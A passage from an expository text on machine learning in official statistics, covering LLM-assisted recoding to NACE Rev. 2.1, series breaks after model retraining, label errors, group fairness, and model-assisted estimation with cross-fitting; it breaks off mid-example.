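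Institutes need to test how much old data to keep. More data generally improve a model, but Insee's older records have worse labels and describe an older economy. In the Dutch case, however, the old websites were essential.

### When the classification itself is revised

A revised classification is harder to handle than drift, because the correct answers change on a fixed date and all the existing labels follow the old rules. European offices are facing this now as NACE, the EU's classification of economic activities, moves from Revision 2 to Revision 2.1.

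In France, the number of detailed codes changes little, from 732 to 746. Insee counts 551 old codes that correspond to exactly one new code, so a table can convert them. The other 181 usually split into two or three codes, though two of them split into 38 each. These 181 are a quarter of the old codes but cover 52% of the 2.7 million records in the training data, so a table can't determine the new code for about 1.4 million firms.

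About 25 experts coded some 30,000 of the difficult records by hand. To relabel the rest, Insee used large language models:

1. Software looks up the firm's old code and lists the new codes it could become.
2. The language model receives the firm's description, the list and the official notes on each code.
3. It picks a code from the list, or answers that the description is too vague.
4. Insee repeats this with three models and takes the majority choice.

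Single models matched the experts in about 75% of cases, and the models' majority choice did so in 78%. About 10% of the experts' codes were not on the list, mostly because the firm's old code had been wrong. Searching the whole classification avoids this problem, but it reduced one model's accuracy from 75% to 65%. The language models' confidence scores did not help find mistakes, because the models were overconfident when wrong.

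Insee combined a million relabelled records with 1.3 million that the table had converted, and retrained its ordinary classifier on them. According to Insee's *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026), the new classifier is about 80% accurate, the same as the old one on the old codes. That is a good result for a method that needed experts for about 1% of the records. But even with equal accuracy, the industry totals will differ if the two classifiers are wrong about different firms.

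*Nordic Approaches to AI-Supported Economic Activity Classification after NACE Rev. 2.1* (Nielsen, Møller and colleagues) describes how Denmark, Sweden and Finland recoded their business registers. None relied on a single method. Denmark mainly used rules and keywords, together with a survey of firms whose codes had split. Sweden let firms choose their new code online and used language models, other algorithms and experts for the rest. Finland tested a trained model and a language model, and both were about 72% accurate.

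Sweden uses its register for administration as well as statistics, so each firm needs the right code. In earlier revisions, several people independently coded the same firms as a check. *Quality Assurance of the Re-coding to NACE Rev. 2.1* (2025), a conference abstract on the Swedish work, warns that the budget may not cover this check for the whole classification, and proposes models as a partial substitute because they can process every firm.

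All three Nordic countries will keep codes under both revisions for several years, Finland until 2030, so that users can continue the old series. When a firm receives a new code, the register usually adds the old code that most often went with it, which can distort the old series. For example, if 1,000 firms have the same new code, and 600 of them would have belonged to old industry A and 400 to old industry B, the rule puts all 1,000 in A. B then loses 400 firms whose activity has not changed. In Finland this could happen almost at once, because from 2025 the old codes depend only on the new ones, although the office still surveys some of the largest firms every year. In Denmark and Sweden the automatic rule applies when a firm registers or changes its code, so the distortion would build up gradually. Assigning old codes at random in the observed proportions would keep the totals about right,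 but more individual firms would have the wrong code.

Nielsen and colleagues expect NACE revisions to become more frequent, which would leave offices less time between one round of relabelling and the next.

### When a better model looks like a change in the economy

Keeping figures comparable over time is often a reason to leave a survey unchanged for as long as possible, as van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2020) note in *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys*. This works less well for a model, because an unchanged model's errors can change as the population changes. Retraining limits this drift but can cause a break in the series.

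Suppose an office replaces its model for identifying online sellers with one that has a higher sensitivity (95%) and specificity (97%). If the true share of online sellers is still 10%, the published share falls from 13.5% to 12.2%. If the true share has risen to 11%, the published share still falls, to 13.1%.

The usual safeguard is a parallel run, in which the office uses the old and new methods side by side. This is expensive for surveys. *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection* (Smith et al., 2024) describes the recommended procedure, which starts with a small experiment inside the existing survey, expands the new method if no major change appears, and keeps a small part of the sample on the old method at the end. But *Measuring discontinuities* (2017), a Statistics Netherlands discussion paper, says most budgets do not allow a parallel run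 large enough to give precise estimates.

Running two models in parallel is much cheaper, because both can classify the same records and nobody has to answer a second questionnaire. Statistics Austria does this after every quarterly retraining, as AIML4OS's *Monitoring* explains. One report shows how often the old and new models agree, how each distributes firms or people over the broadest codes, and how each classifies a set of texts that human coders find difficult. A second report measures accuracy on labelled data. The office also stores which records it used for training and testing, so that it can reconstruct any version of the model.

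Comparing the two models' predictions gives the size of the break but does not show which model is closer to the truth. If the office has labelled cases for both models, it can correct both counts. For the new model of online sellers, the misclassification estimator gives (0.122 − 0.03)/0.92 = 10%, the same as for the old model, so the break disappears apart from sampling error in the two sets of misclassification rates.

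The office may also want to revise earlier years to match the new method. This is called back-casting. The simplest way is to multiply the old figures by the ratio of the new count to the old one, here 12.2/13.5 = 0.90. This is right only for years when the true share was also 10%. In a year when it was 5%, the old model counted 9.3% and the new one would have counted 7.6%, but the ratio gives 8.4%. It is better to run the new model on the old websites, if the office has kept them and the model still works correctly on them. For a revised classification, the office has to convert codes instead, as Denmark has done for every firm back to 2018.

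When there was no parallel run, an office can estimate the break with a time-series model. In its simplest form this is

published figure = trend + seasonal pattern + β × (0 before the change, 1 after) + noise

and β is the estimated size of the break. The method works if the real trend continued smoothly through the change. If a recession began in the same month, β would include part of the recession.

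The UK moved to a new occupation classification in January 2021, in the middle of the pandemic, so a time-series model would have had this difficulty. Machine learning did not cause the miscoding that followed, but a faulty model could cause the same kind of break. The Office for National Statistics could estimate the effect on the broad groups because its labour force survey interviews the same people in successive quarters. It selected people who had been in the same job for at least a year and compared their codes before and after the switch. The new classification explained some of the changes between broad groups, and the Office treated the rest as probable miscoding.

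Repairing the detailed figures took much longer than estimating the damage. The Office had to recode the main job, second job, last job and several other variables for 21 months of interviews, partly by software and partly by hand. It first scheduled the corrected data for release on 3 May 2023, then moved the date to 13 June and finally to 11 July, almost a year after it had announced the fault (ONS, 2023).

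## Errors in training labels and unequal errors between groups

To retrain a model, measure its error rates or correct its totals, a statistical office needs cases whose true category it knows. In practice, its labels come from a person, a register or an older computer program, and some are wrong. These errors can make the corrected totals inaccurate, and they can affect some of the groups compared in a published table more than others.

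### Where labels come from

Offices get labels from four main sources:

- **Past clerical coding.** A long-running survey has many coded answers, which cost nothing extra. They also contain the clerks' mistakes and the habits of one coding team.
- **Edited records.** These show each value before and after correction. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting algorithmic fairness to quality dimensions in machine learning in official statistics*, point out that a model trained on them can at best come close to the existing editing process.
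- **Registers.** Staff at Poland's public employment offices code the vacancies that employers submit. Beręsewicz, Wydmuch and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics*, used these codes to train a classifier for online job advertisements. Employers may submit different jobs from those they advertise online, so the data also included online advertisements that people had coded by hand.
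- **Annotation for the project.** Staff label cases that the office has chosen for the purpose. This costs the most but gives the office control over both the cases and the instructions.

Register codes can come from software too. Spanish law now requires all public registers to use the new national classification of economic activities, and Statistics Spain offers a tool that helps people find the right code for a description. Barragán and colleagues advise offices to pay attention to how registers produce their codes. If people simply accept the tool's suggestions, an office that later trains a model on the register will partly be training it on another model's predictions.

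### How often coders agree

The usual way to check labels is to have two people code the same answers independently. Massing, Wasmer and colleagues (2019), in *How Standardized is Occupational Coding?*, compared several German coding agencies that had coded the same survey answers. Their agreement on four-digit occupation codes, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5. Kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

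κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With hundreds of codes, chance agreement is low. If chance agreement is 2%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two agencies assigned the same code to 51% of answers. Two coders who are each right 71% of the time, and seldom make the same mistake, would agree on about half of the answers (0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50).

Other studies of occupation coding have found agreement ranging from 42% to 89%, according to Langezaal and colleagues. Broader categories usually help. In the US injury survey, most of the staff's mistakes in coding events disappeared at the two-digit level. But Belloni, Brugiavini and colleagues, in *Measurement error in occupational coding*, found a lot of disagreement even about the first digit, which distinguishes only about ten broad groups. They used a program to recode Dutch answers from SHARE, a European survey of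 older people, and its first digit differed from the original for 33.7% of last jobs and 40% of current jobs. Some of these differences must be the program's mistakes, so the figures are not error rates for the original coders.

Products can be easier to label. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) cites a British test with 85 categories of clothing, in which human labellers were consistent 88.8% of the time. The best of five models had an average precision of about 0.79. The same paper cites a comparison of seven algorithms on five occupation datasets, which concluded that the choice of algorithm matters less than the data and how people originally coded them.

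Data can still be useful for some purposes when coders agree poorly on the codes. When Massing and colleagues converted the occupation codes into social status scores, the reliability of the scores was 0.82 to 0.90, presumably because coders tend to confuse jobs of similar status.

### Random and systematic errors

A label error is random if another coder, or the same coder on another day, might well have coded the answer correctly. It is systematic if the same kind of answer gets the same wrong code every time.

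*Do national coding indexes code the same occupations similarly* (Tijdens, 2023) gives examples of systematic differences between countries in occupation coding. Many countries publish an index of job titles with international occupation codes. Tijdens recoded 37,336 of these titles uniformly, and about 72% got the same code as in the national index. The Swedish index, for example, puts a catalogue editor in the group for public relations, while Tijdens puts the job with editors and journalists. Two Swedish coders who followed their index would agree, so double coding would not reveal the difference.

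Random errors in labels mostly average out in training, but systematic ones do not, as with the clerks' codes in the injury survey. In testing, random errors make a model look less accurate than it is. If a model is right about a yes-or-no question 95% of the time and the labels are right 90% of the time, the two will agree on only 86% of cases. Systematic errors in the test labels make a model look more accurate than it is if it has learned the same errors.

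Random label errors can bias a published figure, just as a classifier's mistakes can. If 1% of firms are online platforms and labellers get 2% of firms wrong in each category, the share in the labelled data is about 3%. Estimates of change over time are just as sensitive to these errors. If 5% of people change occupation in a year, and coders give a new code to 20% of those who don't, the survey will show about 24% changing occupation. *The Rise in Occupational Coding Mismatches and Occupational Mobility, 1991–2020* (2025) examines how such mismatches have increased.

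### How a wrong test set spoils a correction

In the earlier example of 1,000 test firms, 100 sold online. The model found 90 of them and wrongly included 45 others. Now suppose that the labellers overlook 20 of the 100 sellers, perhaps because these firms take orders through a marketplace instead of their own website. The effect on the measured error rates depends on whether the model misses the same firms:

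| | Correct labels | 20 sellers overlooked, unrelated to the model's mistakes | 20 overlooked, including the 10 that the model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms labelled as sellers | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Number of these the model finds | 90 | 72 | 80 |
| Measured sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Measured specificity | 95% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Measured accuracy | 94.5% | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| Corrected share of sellers | 10% | 8% | 8% |

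In the last column, the model seems to find every seller, and its measured accuracy is the same as with correct labels. But the misclassification and calibration estimators both give a corrected share of 8%, because with a random test set they adjust the model's count to the share that the labellers would have found. Labelling another 10,000 firms in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error caused by the wrong labels.

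Schenk and Kern describe two ways labellers can also introduce differences between groups unintentionally. When labellers have to choose a code for a vague answer, they may fall back on what is typical of the person's group. Given only "office work", they might code a man as a manager and a woman as a secretary, and the model would then learn to use sex to predict occupation. Uneven allocation of work can also create differences. If a strict labeller handles all the firms in the north and a lenient one all those in the south, the labels will differ between the regions even if the firms do not.

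An office can let labellers answer "unsure", hide details that should not affect the code, and assign cases to labellers at random. Schenk and Kern also suggest publishing an anonymous identifier for each labeller, so that users can account for differences between labellers.

### Building a reference set

Having more than one person label each case in a test set is worth the cost. If three labellers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time, rising to 94.2% with five labellers. But a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that all the labellers make, such as misreading a rule in the same way.

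Offices can also give more weight to better labellers, as *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* proposes for product names. A standard weight for a labeller who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.9 for a labeller who is right 95% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, so the better labeller outvotes three of the weaker ones.

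Discussion among annotators can resolve cases that a vote cannot, because one of them may have noticed a detail the others missed. For *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025), annotators independently annotated 100 documents and met regularly to discuss difficult cases. A narrative entered the final set only if they all agreed, after discussion, that the coding was correct. The researchers also used each annotator's original labels to calculate how far an expert normally departs from the agreed answer.

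Agreement between human annotators is a fairer standard for a model than 100%. In *Measuring Social Integration Through Participation* (2026), four people classified organisations and leisure activities mentioned in interviews. When each person's labels were scored against the majority of the other three, the average F-score on the test set was 78.6%. A model that scored 80% on such a task would be doing about as well as a person. Agreement also varied by question, with an average kappa of 0.78 for the size of a group but 0.58 for how physically active a hobby was, so a single figure for all questions would hide the lower agreement on some of them.

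Anchoring is a risk here too. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) checks an automatic filter for newspaper articles. Under its annotation guidelines, annotators do not see the filter's result, so that the two judgements are independent.

### Choosing which cases to label

Puts and Daas compare designing a labelled data set to designing a sample survey. The cases an office happens to have labels for are often as unrepresentative as the respondents to a web poll.

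Clerks in an automated coding system normally see only the answers for which the model's confidence is low. In the earlier example with a confidence threshold of 80%, they coded 350 of 1,000 answers. The model's best guess was right for 175 of these, so an office that tested the model on the clerks' codes would measure an accuracy of 50%, although its accuracy on all 1,000 answers was 78.7%.

Hard cases are still useful for training, because the model learns more from them than from another thousand plain entries for "teacher". For testing, the office can label all 350 hard answers and a random tenth of the 650 easy ones, and then count each easy answer ten times. The model would be right for about 61 of the 65 easy answers, which gives

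(10 × 61 + 175) / 1,000 = 78.5%

or almost the true figure. The same method lets an office include extra cases from a rare occupation or a small region, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection.

A test set can also be too easy because it leaves out cases that are hard to label. Beręsewicz and colleagues describe a British classifier of job advertisements that reached 91% accuracy on 67,900 advertisements. These were only 34% of the advertisements originally collected, because the tool that supplied the labels could not confidently code the rest. If the classifier had been right for 60% of the remaining 66%, its overall accuracy would have been about 71%. Dropping cases on which labellers disagree also makes a test set easier.

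Switzerland's statistical office has used a model to choose which existing labels to check. Chalimourda, Helbling and Constantin describe the system, NOGAuto, which suggests industry codes from descriptions of firms' activities, in *Improving efficiency in assignment and quality control of NACE codes*. The office ran it on 50,000 codes from an outside administrative database and gave priority to checking those that differed from the model's predictions. Some were obvious errors, such as a firm coded as an architect's office whose description was "human resources". Others may have been correct, because the people who assigned the codes probably had more information than the short description.

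Having experts review the labels a model disagrees with is an efficient way to find errors, but the corrected file should not be used as a test set. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have the wrong label. The model has learned 40 of these errors and gives the right code for the other 60 firms. It also gives a wrong code for 50 of the correctly labelled firms. If experts review every disagreement, they correct the 60 errors and leave the 40. The model now agrees with 95% of the labels, although it is right for only 91% of the firms.

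### Errors that differ between groups

NOGAuto matched the existing code for 90% of 6,408 test descriptions when the office compared only the broadest level, which has 21 industry sections. Its precision was over 98% for agriculture but 87% for manufacturing, so the office is considering separate rules for accepting predictions in different sections. In manufacturing, precision exceeded 95% only when the office required a probability of at least 80%, while in agriculture it did so even when the office accepted every prediction.

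Language may be another source of unequal errors. The office trained the models on French and Italian descriptions and uses an online service to translate German ones into French. Any translation errors therefore affect only firms that describe themselves in German. Chalimourda and colleagues do not report accuracy by language, which would show how much this matters.

A model can have high overall accuracy and a correct national total while seriously distorting a comparison. In this invented example, 20% of firms sell online in both language groups, but the model misses many more sellers in the smaller one:

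| | Majority language | Minority language | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 97.4% | 90.4% | 96.7% |
| True share | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Counted share | 20.6% | 13.6% | 19.9% |
| Corrected with national error rates | 20.8% | 13.0% | 20.0% |

A reader of the published table would conclude that minority-language firms are a third less likely to sell online. The national correction makes this false gap slightly wider, because it uses a sensitivity that is too high for the minority. Correcting each group with its own error rates would remove the gap. However, a random test set of 1,000 firms would contain only about 20 online sellers from the minority, so their estimated sensitivity would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect the problem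 but not to correct it well.

The same thing can happen with age, region or firm size, wherever the training data contain few cases or people describe things differently. Rare occupations almost always have few training cases.

### Fairness as a dimension of quality

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether models treat groups of people differently, usually when the models help decide who gets a loan, a job or a place on a course. Schenk and Kern argue that statistical offices should make similar checks on their own models. They add robustness to an existing quality framework for statistical algorithms, which has five dimensions (accuracy, timeliness, cost-effectiveness, explainability and reproducibility). A model can do well on any of these dimensions on average but badly for some group, so they want offices to check each one by group.

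To illustrate this, they trained random forests on German employment records to predict which newly unemployed people would still be out of work a year later:

- **Accuracy.** The average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.667 overall but ranged from 0.417 to 0.8 across 48 groups defined by citizenship, sex, age and region. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.
- **Robustness.** They trained a new model each year and tested it on the next year's data. Overall performance was stable, but the difference between Germans and non-Germans in the share of long-term unemployed people the model missed grew considerably. The predictions also exaggerated the true difference in long-term unemployment between the two groups.
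- **Reproducibility.** Small changes to the model's settings changed who was on the list of people at high risk. Any two lists overlapped by 83% to 87% for Germans and 80% to 87% for non-Germans.
- **Explainability.** In a simplified version of the model, older age raised the predicted risk for Germans but played no visible role for non-Germans.

A faster or cheaper source may lose its advantage once the office has spent time and money correcting the errors for particular groups.

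Much of the wide variation in accuracy across groups could be due to chance. In a group of 50 people, ten of whom stay unemployed, the score has a standard error of about 0.09. Across 48 such groups, scores from about 0.48 to 0.85 would be normal even if the model worked equally well for everyone. Scores vary most among the non-German groups, which are smaller, but the simple average for these groups is 0.61, not far below the 0.64 for German groups. Schenk and Kern acknowledge that small groups may explain part of the variation. The exaggerated gap between Germans and non-Germans is more worrying for a statistical office, because it would appear directly in a published comparison.

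Schenk and Kern also argue that fairness should be a separate quality dimension, because some groups can disappear from the data before anyone fits a model. Software that removes outliers may delete correct records of unusual people. Software that links two files by name may fail more often for foreign names with several spellings. They propose that offices count how many records each group loses at each step and publish large losses along with the data.

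Most of these checks measure accuracy and coverage by group, which a careful office would want to do anyway. With a separate dimension, the main change would be that the office has to decide which groups to check. That decision is partly legal and ethical, and an office has no reason to make it if it measures accuracy only for the whole population.

### Which fairness measures suit statistics

Fairness researchers have three common requirements for groups. The earlier example of online sellers in the capital and a rural region shows how each applies to a published share:

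| | Capital | Rural region | Requirement if the two must be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 2% | – |
| Counted share | 22% | 6.7% | Independence |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | Separation |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | Separation |
| Precision | 82% | 27% | Sufficiency |

Independence means that the model selects the same share of each group. This may be a reasonable aim when a city allocates places on a training course, but a statistic that showed equal shares would be false if the true shares differed.

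Separation means that error rates are equal across groups, and sufficiency means that a prediction is equally reliable in every group. The model satisfies separation, yet the shares counted from its predictions still understate the gap between the regions. The misclassification estimator can use national error rates only if separation holds, and the calibration estimator can use national proportions only if sufficiency holds. When the true shares differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both requirements, so the office has to know which one its correction relies on.

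Schenk and Kern recommend that statistical offices use measures based on errors. An office already has a duty to be accurate, but it does not make decisions about individuals and cannot know what its users will consider just. Error rates also apply to firms as easily as to people. For a published total, though, the office also needs to know the bias within each group.

Making errors more equal between groups can also make the main figure less accurate, as it did when Scholtus and van Delden retrained their cybercrime model. Some fairness methods reduce accuracy for one group to match that of another, which would be pointless in a statistical table.

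Individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar predictions, conflicts with the random draws that statistical offices use in imputation. The draws give different education levels to people with identical records, which would be hard to defend if those levels decided who got a job.

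## Margins of error for estimates that rest on predictions

After an office has checked its labels and error rates, it still needs a margin of error to publish with the figure, and the model's test accuracy is not enough to calculate one. A model that classifies 94.5% of firms correctly could give a share of online sellers anywhere from 5.5 percentage points too low to 5.5 points too high, depending on how many of its mistakes are missed sellers and how many are firms wrongly counted as sellers.

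### What the margin has to cover

Suppose an office draws 10,000 random firms, runs the model on their websites and corrects the count with error rates from 1,000 test firms. Chance enters in four places:

- **Sampling.** Another random sample of 10,000 firms would contain slightly more or fewer online sellers.
- **Model fitting.** Other training firms would have produced a slightly different model.
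- **Prediction error.** Even a well-fitted model is wrong about some firms, and how many varies from sample to sample.
- **Estimated error rates.** Another 1,000 test firms would give a different sensitivity and specificity.

With the misclassification estimator, sampling and prediction error together give the corrected share a standard error of 0.40 points. Uncertainty in the error rates, which are estimated from a limited test set, contributes 0.85 points, so the full standard error is √(0.40² + 0.85²) = 0.94 points. An office that ignored this uncertainty would publish 10% ± 0.8 points instead of 10% ± 1.8 points. Model fitting adds no further error here, because the error rates come from running the model in use on the test firms. Fitting error matters when an office publishes predictions without such a check.

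For example, a training sample that happened to contain too many high earners might make a model predict €300 too much for everyone. The estimated average income would then also be €300 too high.

Published margins of error usually don't cover non-response, gaps in the data, wrong labels or drift since the last test. Puts and Daas add human perception to this list, because the people who label cases can misread an image or be influenced by the social context. The omitted errors can be far larger than the margin, as they were in the uncorrected Dutch count of firearm incidents.

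### The dispute over models

Statistical offices have traditionally preferred design-based inference, which treats only the selection of the sample as random. De Broe, Struijs and colleagues (2020), in *Updating the Paradigm of Official Statistics*, argued for a wider role for models at Statistics Netherlands. They accept that design-based estimates are robust, which suits a production team with little time to examine a model. But this robustness helps little when the sample is small.

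Suppose that 6% of a town's workforce is unemployed and the survey reached 50 of its workers. The standard error is 3.4 points, so a typical 95% interval runs from below zero to almost 13%. A model that borrows information from similar towns and earlier months might have a standard error of 0.8 points and a bias of 1 point. Its typical error is √(0.8² + 1²) = 1.3 points. To match that without a model, the office would need about 340 respondents in this town alone. More detailed and more frequent figures therefore require either models or much larger samples, which cost money and take up respondents' time.

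De Broe and colleagues also argue that surveys depend on more assumptions than their defenders admit. Selection bias is close to zero only if everyone responds, and response rates are falling. People also misreport their own behaviour. Statistical offices already use complex models to adjust for non-response, edit data and estimate figures for small areas. One Dutch time-series model made estimates from the monthly consumer confidence survey more precise by combining the survey with the mood of public social media messages.

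De Broe and colleagues would let an office use models only to estimate missing data for periods it has data for, which rules out forecasts. They say the inputs should relate directly to the topic, and the office should test the model against alternatives. The model should also withstand outliers and stay stable over time. They concede that deep learning fits the rule about inputs badly, because nobody selects the inputs by hand. As a warning, they cite Google's system for predicting flu in the United States from search terms, which after some years turned out to mostly detect the season.

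Statistics Netherlands' *Big data in official statistics* (2020) also argues that offices "should not be afraid to use models" if they document them and make their use transparent. Meertens and colleagues cite De Broe's paper when they describe a paradigm shift towards model-based statistics, but that paper denies that there is one and argues that offices should keep their established methods and add to them.

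Defenders of design-based inference answer that an office knows how it drew its sample but can only assume a model. Barragán and colleagues write that design-based inference is valid by construction, whereas model-based inference is often more accurate but can be invalid if the model is wrong. The office could then publish a wrong estimate with a small margin of error.

Suppose an office wants to know what firms spend on training. There are 90,000 small firms with five employees each, which spend €300 per employee, and 10,000 large firms with 100 employees each, which spend €500 per employee. The true total is €635 million. The office samples 500 firms of each size and assumes that spending per employee is the same at all firms. Most employees in the sample work for large firms, so the office estimates €490 per employee and €711 million in total, which is 12% too high. Sampling more firms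 in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around €711 million. The ordinary weighted estimate, in which each small firm counts 180 times and each large firm 20 times, is right on average without any assumption about spending.

An analyst would probably notice this mistake, but a similar one in a neural network with 50 inputs is harder to see. Flexible algorithms avoid the assumption of a single rate, but they can learn slowly. In the usual formulas, quadrupling the number of respondents halves the sampling error. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (An, Dagdoug and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical worst-case rate for learning an unknown smooth relationship. At that rate, halving the error of a model with two inputs takes 16 times as many respondents. When an office simply adds up predictions, the model's error becomes part of the total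 and can exceed the ordinary sampling error.

Which side is right depends largely on sample size. With 5,000 respondents, the standard error for unemployment is 0.34 points, and the model with a bias of 1 point is clearly worse. But the bias is known here only because the example is invented. A real office can tell when an interval is wide, but it cannot measure its model's bias without true values to compare the predictions with.

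### Correcting predictions with a random sample

If the office does have true values for a random sample, it can use the model's predictions without having to trust them. The simplest method is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians described in 1976. The office adds up the predictions for the whole population and then adds the weighted errors that it observes in the sample:

Ŷ = Σ f(xᵢ) (everyone) + Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) (sample)

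Suppose a model predicts the turnover of all 10,000 firms in a region, and the predictions add up to €2,000 million. The office then collects the true turnover of 100 random firms, each with a weight of 100. The predictions for these firms are €8,000 too high on average, so the correction is 100 × 100 × (−€8,000) = −€80 million, and the corrected estimate is €1,920 million.

Over all possible samples, the average correction equals the total prediction error in the population, and adding that error to the predictions gives the true total. The estimator is therefore unbiased however bad the model is, as long as the office trained the model on other data. A good model reduces the margin of error. For a simple random sample of n firms out of N, the variance of the estimated average is

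(1 − n/N) × Sₑ² / n

where Sₑ is the standard deviation of the prediction errors. If the firms' turnover has a standard deviation of €150,000 and the errors have one of €40,000, the standard error of the total falls from about €150 million to €40 million.

If the errors had a standard deviation of €200,000, the estimate would still be unbiased, but it would be less precise than the sample without the model. The generalized regression estimator largely avoids this by deciding from the sample how much the predictions should count:

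average of true values in sample + λ × (average prediction in population − average prediction in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate that doesn't use the model. For the online sellers, with 1,000 labelled firms, the difference estimator has a standard error of 0.73 points. The best λ is 0.66, which lowers the standard error to 0.63, the same as for the calibration estimator. For a yes-or-no prediction and a simple random sample, the estimator with the best λ is identical to the calibration estimator.

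Survey statisticians call this approach model-assisted estimation, because the model improves precision but the estimate's validity depends on random sampling. Machine learning researchers introduced the same formulas in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference (PPI). *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the basic version is algebraically the difference estimator and that an extension called PPI++ is the generalized regression estimator.

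The two traditions differ in what they treat as random. A survey statistician estimates the average of one fixed population and has a prediction for everyone in it. Prediction-powered inference treats both the labelled and the unlabelled cases as draws from an unlimited population, so the average prediction is uncertain too. Suppose the office had predictions only for a separate random sample of 500 firms, with a standard deviation of €140,000. The standard error of average turnover would then be

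√(40,000²/100 + 140,000²/500) = €7,430

instead of about €4,000. With predictions for tens of thousands of firms, the difference hardly matters.

Mozer also warns against applying one overall correction when comparing groups, which causes the same kind of problem as correcting each group with national error rates. If a model overstates a rate by 2 points in the north and 6 in the south, subtracting the same amount from both leaves the south 4 points too high compared with the north.

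*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the method to weighted surveys. It argues that predictions alone are not trustworthy, but that even a model that predicts individuals only moderately well can be worth using if predictions are cheap and interviews expensive. Both files must represent the same population and measure the inputs in compatible ways. For example, the correction is not valid if the predictions cover only firms with websites and the survey covers all firms.

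### When the model has already seen the sample

Many offices have only one sample with true values and want to use it both to train the model and to correct it, which can produce badly wrong estimates. An and colleagues give an extreme example, shown here for a population of 1,000 people who all have the value 1. The office samples 200 of them and trains a model that memorises the sample, so it predicts 1 for those 200 people and 0 for everyone else. The predictions add up to 200, and because the model makes no errors on the sample, the correction is zero. The office therefore publishes a total of 200 instead of 1,000, with a standard error of zero.

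Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) explain in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* that a highly adaptive model fits the sampled cases too closely, so its errors on them look too small and the margin of error is too narrow. The remedy is cross-fitting, in which the office randomly divides the population in two, trains one model on the sampled people in each half and uses it to predict for the other half. Each person's prediction error then comes from a model that was not trained on that person's data.

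An and colleagues tested this by drawing 20,000 random samples from each of several artificial populations. The table shows the results for samples of 1,000 from a population of 5,000, in which the variable of interest had a curved relationship with three of 20 inputs. The mean squared error is a percentage of that of the ordinary weighted estimate, which uses no model:

| Method | 95% intervals containing the truth, same data | With cross-fitting | Mean squared error, same data | With cross-fitting |
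|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 94.1% | 94.7% | 103% | 106% |
| Random forest | 59.7% | 94.5% | 31% | 25% |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.1% | 94.9% | 161% | 81% |
| Regression tree | 49.7% | 94.7% | 60% | 42% |

Without cross-fitting, the random forest's estimate was much more accurate than the ordinary one, but its stated margin of error was far too small. The intervals contained the true value 75.9% of the time with samples of 200 people and only 59.7% with samples of 1,000, because the forest had a small bias that shrank more slowly than the margin did. Linear regression had an almost correct margin but did not improve the estimate, because it fitted a straight line to a curved relationship.

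Cross-fitting makes estimates less accurate in small samples because each model learns from only half of the data. With 200 people and a linear relationship, it raised the forest's mean squared error from 61% to 69% of the ordinary estimate's. This loss is small compared with the benefit of a reliable margin of error. Margins can also be wrong in imputation without cross-fitting. *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) found that, in its worst case, intervals meant to be right 95% of the time were right only 75.1% of the time without it.

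### Splitting the sample many times

With a single split, the result depends partly on who happens to land in which half. Sanguiao Sande and Zhang (2020), in *Design-unbiased statistical learning in survey sampling*, proposed splitting the sample many times, each time training on one part and correcting the predictions with the weighted errors in the other, then averaging the results. The average over all possible splits is exactly unbiased, even in a small sample, whereas the usual regression estimator is only approximately unbiased.

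Zhang, Sanguiao-Sande and Lee, in *Design-based predictive inference*, went a step further. They leave the predictions uncorrected and use the splits to measure how far off the total is likely to be. Barragán and colleagues describe the method as part of Statistics Spain's work on machine learning. For a sample of 100 people from a population of 1,000, it works like this:

1. **Split.** The office randomly chooses 80 of the 100 for training and keeps 20 for testing.
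2. **Predict.** It fits the model to the 80 and predicts values for the 900 people outside the sample.
3. **Measure.** It compares the predictions for the 20 test people with their true values. They are a random sample of the 920 people the model has not seen, so each of them stands for 45 of the 900 outside the sample.
4. **Repeat.** It does this with, say, 1,000 random splits and averages the predictions.
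5. **Add up.** The estimate is the sum of the 100 true values and the 900 averaged predictions.

If the predictions are 0.5 too high on average for the test people, the estimated bias of the total is 900 × 0.5 = 450. Squaring it would overstate the squared bias on average, because an estimate from 20 people is noisy. If the true bias were zero and the standard error were 300, the squared estimate would still average 90,000. The method therefore subtracts an estimate of this excess. It also allows for the random scatter of the prediction errors and for the variation that averaging over the splits removes. The resulting estimate of the mean squared error is unbiased, whatever algorithm produced the predictions.

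The only randomness here comes from drawing and splitting the sample. Zhang and colleagues give a small example. Four people have the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the office samples two of them and uses their average to predict the other two. If it draws 1 and 2, it predicts 1.5 for people whose values are 3 and 6, and the average squared error is 11.25. The other five possible samples give 8, 1.25, 7.25, 5 and 9.25. The expected squared error is the average of all six, which is 7, and calculating it requires no assumptions about how the four values arose.

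Zhang and colleagues tried the method on an artificial population of 1,000 in which the value of interest depended on two inputs. They deliberately used a wrong model, a straight line based on only one of the inputs, and drew 250 samples of 100, with 1,000 splits each:

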